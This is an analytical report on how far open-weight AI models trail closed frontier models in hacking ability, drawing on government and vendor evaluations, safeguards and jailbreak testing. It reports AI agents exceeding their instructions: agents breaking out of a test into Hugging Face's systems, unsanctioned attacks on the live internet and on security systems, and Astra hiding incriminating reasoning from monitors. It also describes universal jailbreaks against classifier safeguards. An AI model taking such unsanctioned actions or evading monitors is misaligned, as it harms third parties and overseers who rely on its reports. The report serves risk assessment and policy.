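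The inference is reasonable, since a small model trained to imitate a larger one will usually be less capable. But it depends on the tests of Muse Spark being sound, and it doesn't cover capabilities that someone could add to Glimmer by training it further. Meta also reports that Muse Spark complied with fewer requests for cyber misuse than comparable models. That offers little reassurance about Glimmer, because its weights are public. Meta had made a similar choice with Code World Model, an earlier open release, when it left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models.

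Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version is closer to OpenAI's study because it measured hacking ability directly. But it measured how much ability the filtering had removed, rather than how much an attacker could restore. Anthropic tested an altered model, GLM-5.3 without its restrictions, but it was a competitor testing weights that were already public, so the results could no longer affect the release.

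Developers may run worst-case tests without publishing them. In the United States, they face little pressure from the White House to run or publish such tests, since its voluntary cyber reviews of frontier models don't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

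## Mythos, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: the closed frontier under test

In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss failed even easy cyber ranges unless it got hints. Eight months later, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range simulating a corporate attack. It did so unaided in three of its ten attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

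AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts in AISI's first report on it, covered in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's May figure is three of ten.

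With so few attempts, the gap between three and six could partly be luck. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview improved, because no model had finished it before. The earlier version got stuck in the office network that leads to the control system.

In both ranges, nobody defends the network and the model starts inside it, so it doesn't have to break in as a real attacker would. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who paid for more computing could expect to do somewhat better.

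AISI's isolated tasks are also nearly too easy to test the best closed models. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of the expert-level tasks. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference too small to show which is better.

AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But the suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, so the suite can no longer measure how capable the model is. In July AISI reported that it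 had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may have relied on shortcuts.

AISI suspects that these skills are a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently. If that's right, open models will acquire them too as they get better at programming, whether or not their developers want them to.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

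OpenAI had cleared gpt-oss for release because it fell below "High" in the company's Preparedness Framework. The level above High is "Critical". A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6, released in the summer of 2026, as High. It found that the model's stronger versions could discover vulnerabilities and write pieces of exploits, but couldn't carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by themselves. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating, OpenAI's first at that level.

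The most important evidence comes from two laboratory tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break in. The experts monitored the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. ExploitBench stops short of testing a complete attack like this.

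In the other test, Astra attacked the core of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours it had found several previously unknown flaws and used one of them to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine.

OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, to check Astra's abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws and no set route to the goal. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, solved 34. Astra's discoveries included a flaw in a widely used database program that would let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it.

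| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a demonstrated flaw into a working exploit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what compiled programs do (best of four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
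| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks (Irregular) | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

The ExploitBench and ExploitGym figures come from OpenAI, as reported in Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Astra's perfect ExploitBench score means it exploited all 41 bugs to run its own code, within five tries each. Lee and Brumley had seen Mythos Preview do this with 18. But OpenAI believes Astra's score is inflated, because the model's training data probably included information about old V8 flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned bug, then recalled and used one from the following year.

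OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra was again far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two zero-days during the test. Its lead is narrower on ExploitGym, which gives no credit for partial progress or for exploiting the wrong flaw.

Astra is much better than its predecessor at breaking into systems but no better at evading detection, a result that has received too little attention. Tests on AISI's undefended ranges can't reveal this limitation, but it would matter a great deal in an attack on a company with a competent security team.

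Irregular's findings also fit poorly with the Critical rating. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra exploited a browser in Irregular's test, the browser's content sandbox was switched off. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer helpers. But OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two in detail without naming them, so outsiders can't check how broad the ability is. The rating looks like a reasonable precaution. The evidence that Astra can break into some very well-protected software is strong, but the evidence that it can do so generally is weaker.

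### Public and vetted versions

These scores measure what a model can do with few restrictions, but most customers get a more restricted version. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now put their most capable hacking configurations behind separate access tiers.

Anthropic's public model is Fable 5, and its model for vetted users is Mythos 5. Their predecessor, Mythos Preview, went to participants in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme that Anthropic announced alongside it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) notes the company's claim that the model is too powerful for general release.

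OpenAI has specialised models too, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, but with Astra it mostly applies different restrictions to a single model. Organisations apply for their teams to join its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Individuals verify their identity and must turn on extra account security. Those who qualify can use Daybreak Blue, a setting that loosens restrictions for defensive work. When Astra launched, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work and planned to extend Daybreak Blue afterwards.

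OpenAI tested Astra on requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that proves a flaw is usable. Astra completed 2.4% of them with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

An ordinary customer who follows the rules therefore gets very little of the ability that earned Astra its rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned the safeguards may also slow or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

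A company's decision to restrict its own model also does little if a competitor sells something similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that GPT-5.5 was already in ChatGPT while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a small group. The article suggests that Anthropic was more careful than it needed to be, or that it restricted the model partly because it was short of computing power.

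That comparison used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, however. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that Glasswing participants received a much stronger version. Still, a model that could sometimes finish The Last Ones was on general sale within weeks of the first completion. What kept that ability from criminals was mainly the set of safeguards around GPT-5.5. (OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-5.6. At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners.)

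### How well the safeguards held

OpenAI backs up the model's own refusals with two stages of classifiers. A fast classifier looks for conversations about sensitive subjects such as hacking and passes them to a slower model, which compares each reply with a list of threats and blocks dangerous replies. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also monitored the model's internal activity during higher-risk uses. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply and releases it only if it passes a separate check.

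AISI red-teamed the GPT-5.5 safeguards, which means it had experts try to break them. In six hours, it developed a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests without being adapted to each. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

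OpenAI also reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. This result has some value, but it mostly shows that OpenAI can fix a bypass once somebody has reported it, and a criminal who finds one won't report it.

AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI's account as relayed by the security company Penligent. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. They also seemed not to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests, which matters because a jailbreak that makes the model less capable is of little use to an attacker. OpenAI reproduced and blocked these attacks, but AISI expected that further work would find similar ones.

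Safeguards have improved, at least in some areas. In December 2025 AISI reported that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. But AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested. Attack methods have improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

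OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% for GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released later in September and rated High, refused 79.8%.

These figures cover only the models' refusal training, without classifiers or monitoring. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI made the prompts with programs instructed to get past earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise the attacks, OpenAI produced half the prompts with a program whose output it had kept out of Astra's training. About one prompt in twelve still succeeded, and a real attacker can keep trying.

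OpenAI then tested Astra with all its safeguards on. Old jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's automated search found new ones that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI says it has taken measures against them. Part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours on high-end graphics chips, and the search program had access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, which outsiders don't have.

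Four private red-teaming companies also tried to find jailbreaks, and were told which stage had blocked them. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's hacking ability remained. A weaker bypass that helps with one step of an attack might not count, though OpenAI recognises in its threat model that an attacker could combine many small, permitted steps.

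It's hard to estimate from these results how much effort a criminal would need. AISI's specialists took six hours, but they do this for a living and presumably didn't have to worry about being banned partway through. A criminal who buys or copies a working universal jailbreak doesn't need their skill, though, and can use it until the developer notices and blocks it. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind.

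A determined expert could get past the safeguards on the strongest public models through at least the summer of 2026, but Astra has probably made this much harder. Bypassing a closed model's safeguards still takes far more work than altering an open model, but it gives access to a much more capable model, so well-funded attackers may find it worthwhile.

### Theft and agents that exceed their instructions

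The jailbreak tests all concern misuse by a malicious customer, and criminals and state-backed groups have already misused Claude in this way. The tests don't cover cases where someone steals a closed model's weights or takes over a vetted user's account, or where an agent attacks a system that nobody told it to attack.

Theft of the weights would probably be the worst outcome for misuse, because the thief would have a frontier model under no more outside control than an open-weight one. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra, limits which staff can access them and restricts outgoing connections from its systems. Jailbreak tests can't measure how well those defences would hold against a foreign intelligence service.

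A stolen Daybreak Blue account would be less valuable than the weights but easier to get. The thief could use Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, but OpenAI would still be monitoring the account and could shut it down. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

The best-known case of agents exceeding their instructions is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. Astra wasn't among them. The breach is strong evidence that current agents can harm a real organisation and that OpenAI had contained its tests badly. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented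 the breach. Even if that is wrong, the breach doesn't show how often a malicious customer would succeed, because no customer had asked for the attack or talked the agents past a safeguard.

AISI had a similar incident in its own laboratory. On 28 July it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, both in configurations that customers can't buy.

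Tests since then have given mixed results on whether Astra is better behaved. OpenAI built a simulation in which a model stuck on a very hard exploit task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But in September AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right, because a model can improve in the situation its developer anticipated and get worse in another.

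Monitoring may also catch less than it used to. One of OpenAI's systems reads Astra's written reasoning as it works and looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in this reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A malicious customer who had got past the refusals could give the same instruction, although the separate misuse monitors would still read the requests and replies.

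## GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3: how far open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a capability lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026 AISI published its first such figure for hacking. It had tested two Chinese models that looked likely to be the strongest open models at release, DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in June, and concluded that they trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

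The lag between closed and open models is roughly how long defenders with access to the closed models have to prepare. Defenders without that access benefit much less from those months.

### How AISI measured the lag

AISI gives open and closed models the same tasks, looks for the closed model that did about as well as the open one, and counts the months between their release dates. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 isolated tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's full suite has 96 tasks, but it used only 70 so that it could compare the results with older ones.

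GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of February 2026, which gives a lag of four months. The match held at all four levels of difficulty, though the hardest level has only eight tasks and 40 attempts per model. V4-Pro's closest match was Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Choosing the match takes some judgement, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, places V4-Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which would put its lag at five to eight months.

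AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was already behind the frontier in hacking when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on this range must be more than seven months. AISI's headline figure therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

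AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, but GLM-5.2 also struggled with long attacks in Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model at a similar level to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, with comparable technical depth on short tasks. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attacks, GLM-5.2 solved nothing, and the three closed models did better. GLM-5.2 often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to use that progress in the remaining steps.

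### A second estimate from CAISI

The American institute CAISI reached a similar figure by another route. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each model gets a single ability score for hacking, which CAISI estimates from several benchmarks at once. The method comes from the study of exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

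1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) solves it half the time. CAISI fits both values to all the results together, then plots ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it 91% of the time and one 400 points lower would solve it 9% of the time.

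On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. When CAISI included mathematics, science and software engineering, GLM-5.2 was level only with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI had earlier estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Open model | Tester and test | Closest closed model | Lag |
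|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, isolated tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| V4-Pro | AISI, isolated tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
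| V4-Pro | CAISI, all subjects | Not a single model | About 8 months |

(The lag did not keep shrinking with each release. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the later GLM-5.3 the lag in his title, on Epoch AI's own index.)

A lag in months also doesn't show how much weaker the open model is. If the length of task that frontier models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as frontier models can, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, so the difference by June was probably larger. AISI cautions against using its four-month result to predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

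GLM-5.2 scored below closed models in CAISI's hacking tests. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It solved 39.3% of CAISI's difficult capture-the-flag challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. For hacking, these scores don't support the earlier claim in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent.

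### What the cheap runs cost

The open models were cheaper to run. AISI calculated that a range run using the full 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

But the attacker pays these prices for a fixed amount of text, whether or not the attack succeeds. The average price of a successful attack is the price of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. Suppose a closed model costs $85 a run and completes the range in six runs out of ten. Each completed attack then costs about $142. At $46 a run, GLM-5.2 would have to succeed in about one run out of three to match that, while V4-Pro would have to succeed in only one out of about 120.

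The six-in-ten figure comes from Mythos Preview, and neither Opus model came close to it, so this price comparison is only an illustration. GLM-5.2 is less than 50% cheaper, so a modest drop in reliability would cancel out the saving. V4-Pro is so much cheaper that it could fail nearly every time and still cost less per completed run. However, AISI reports no completed run for either GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, and if a model never gets past a certain step, an attacker gains nothing by paying for more runs.

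AISI's other price comparison comes closer to the price of success because it covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Tasks that both models solve every time have to be fairly easy, so the figures suggest that an attacker could save a great deal on routine work, such as checking many programs for familiar mistakes, but they don't give the price of a difficult exploit.

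These are also the prices the developers advertise for their own hosted services. AISI ran the open models elsewhere and notes that real costs may vary. If an attacker buys V4-Pro from DeepSeek at the advertised price, DeepSeek could see the requests. Keeping the work private means renting or buying enough hardware to run a very large model. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the larger gpt-oss, and CAISI ran it on cloud servers with high-end Nvidia chips. A group that keeps such a machine busy might still pay little per attack, but someone who wants a single private run can't expect to get it for a few dollars.

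### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it in the meantime. Because of how Moonshot was hosting it, they ran only a few of their tests, and they called the result preliminary. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and with the American models best at hacking, whose system-level safeguards the testers had switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

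| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| V8 bugs exploited to run the model's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that the American models are unnamed. They probably include newer models than those in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report. Mythos Preview scored only 57.2% in that report, and OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2's score rose by three points between the two reports, so differences of that size don't mean much. The 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American average is far too large to explain that way.

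The second line of the table is the most important. Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from partial progress, such as crashing the program. It never used a V8 bug to take control, so an attacker would have got no working browser exploit from it in this test. The American models would have produced one for about half the bugs.

On The Last Ones, by contrast, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but the one success shows that a model anyone can now download is capable of the attack. Four publicly released closed models had also completed the range in earlier tests, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten.

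The lag therefore depends heavily on the measure used. Open models were only about three months behind in first completing The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview did in April and Kimi K3 did in July. They were about five months behind by average progress, since Kimi K3's 17 steps are close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6. No open model had run code through a V8 bug. The institutes give no lag in months for Kimi K3. They estimated its overall hacking ability on CAISI's scale from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models.

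The completed range run matters more than the missing browser exploits for badly defended hospitals and town councils, because an intruder may never need a browser exploit to break into them. The range is still easier than a real network, partly because its designers deliberately included a path to the goal.

AISI had said it would run the GLM-5.2 tests on Kimi K3 once K3's weights were public. As of late October 2026, its publications included no such retest. The two institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but it remains preliminary.

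Irregular did test a copy of Kimi K3 that it ran itself, and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. Irregular found it much better than GLM-5.2 at recovering from failed approaches and keeping track of its progress. It was also the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve any part of CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored zero on that suite, and closed models began solving challenges in early 2026, so by this measure too the lag was only a few months.

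On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, Kimi K3 made progress but solved no challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226. Irregular says Kimi K3 mainly lacks the reliability and efficiency to finish long, difficult operations, rather than basic security knowledge. This is consistent with the joint test, where Kimi K3 could complete an attack but usually didn't.

### Token limits and better tools

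All these figures depend on how well the testers elicited the models' abilities, and AISI admits that it made no special effort to do so for the open ones. A fixed token limit can penalise a model that reasons at length, because the model may run out of tokens before it finishes. Limits also differ in how they count tokens. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so rereading can use up most of a limit that counts all tokens equally. In its budget for capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI counts the model's output in full and total input at only 2%, then adds a separate amount for new input. A limit of one million tokens weighted this way may allow far more work than it seems to.

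AISI's check suggests that the limit didn't distort its result on isolated tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models. Closed models also benefit from higher token limits. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest closed models would succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they can handle.

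The objection is stronger for the ranges. Kimi K3 might have completed more attacks with a budget of more than 100 million tokens, but nobody has published that test. More tokens are less likely to have helped GLM-5.2, because AISI found that it stalled at step 11. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of its plan, in which case better tools might help.

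Engineers call those tools the harness, the software that lets a model run commands, shows it the results, stores its notes and controls when it stops. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* covers two vendor tests that show how much the harness can matter. Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested models on a common web flaw that lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. The score combines how many real flaws a system finds with how many of its reports are right. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system, built for this kind of work, scored between 53% and 61%.

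The gap between the two Claude Code set-ups was larger than GLM-5.2's two-point lead over the better one, so that lead doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is the better model. The other vendor, Graphistry, ran 59 security challenges. GLM-5.2 solved 28, more than any other open model and as many as some set-ups with closed models, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. Both companies sell the software that scored highest in their tests, so they have an interest in showing that the software matters. Neither test compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model while both used the best harness, which would be the more useful experiment.

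Small changes to the test set-up can also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.AI recommends, which consists mostly of instructions for laying out the answer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI doesn't report a similar effect for hacking, but a poorly chosen set-up could have a larger effect on an attack with hundreds of steps.

Another way to get more out of open models is to use several of them. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Noah Lebovic (2026), who writes the security blog Dual Use, tested this on ten real vulnerabilities that his team had found but not published. A model got full marks on a scenario only if it found and exploited the flaw by itself. V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, but the two tended to succeed on different scenarios. When Lebovic counted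 the better of their two results on each scenario, the pair matched Opus 4.7.

Lebovic acknowledges that this gives the pair twice as many tokens. He considers it fair because cost is usually the limit in practice, and a complete run through the ten scenarios cost $3.57 with V4-Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7. This is reasonable for an attacker, who can run both models and keep whatever works. It is less convincing as a comparison of ability, because ten scenarios are very few and Opus 4.7 would probably also have scored higher if Lebovic had run it twice and kept the better result.

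The evidence suggests that a skilled attacker with good tools could get more from these models than the government testers did, particularly when looking for flaws in ordinary web applications, though how much more is uncertain. When OpenAI tried to improve gpt-oss's hacking with extra training and several methods, it gained very little. None of these experiments included the task on which the open models did worst, taking control of a program through a V8 bug.

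### Distillation and inflated scores

Tests may instead make open models look better than they are. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and American officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this without permission. The White House argued in a memo of 23 April 2026 that models made this way "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" but don't match the full performance of the original.

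CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on an unpublished programming benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about 6 points. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%, a gap of about 36 points. Z.AI claims that GLM-5.2's coding ability is roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

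That doesn't prove distillation. Z.AI may instead have tuned the model for well-known tests, or the training data may have included the answers. PortBench also tests a different skill, translating whole programs from one language to another, and leaves strong models more room to pull ahead. Whatever the cause, it is a reason for caution about CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2's hacking is only four months behind, because the two hacking benchmarks on which CAISI reports the model's scores, ExploitBench and the capture-the-flag challenges, are both public.

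*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on unpublished vulnerabilities, which no developer could have trained a model on. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, the model its developer allegedly distilled it from. One of the flaws it had to find and exploit allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also beat Opus 4.6, and a small Qwen model that can run on a laptop in compressed form beat it on some scenarios.

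Lebovic agrees that the White House's description had been accurate until shortly before. The previous large Qwen model had good public scores but did very badly on his test. He also found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 remained ahead of GLM-5.1. So a distilled model isn't always a weaker copy of its teacher, but public scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it is.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so text collected from Claude would contain few examples of how to write an exploit.

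If the theory is right, safeguards on closed models stop individual criminals and also slow the spread of hacking skill to open models. But the accusation is unproven. A simpler explanation is that exploiting V8 is very hard, and most closed models couldn't do it a few months earlier either. Any such protection might also be temporary. A program can check whether an exploit works, as ExploitBench does, so a developer could train a model by trial and error without copying another model's answers.

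### Refusals in the released models

AISI and CAISI tested the open models as their developers had released them, with refusal training in place, and it barely interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's isolated tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network.

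When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals, the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage. It still refused most of them when CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but don't mention a crime.

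SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability. It also compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it, The Next Web reports. SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

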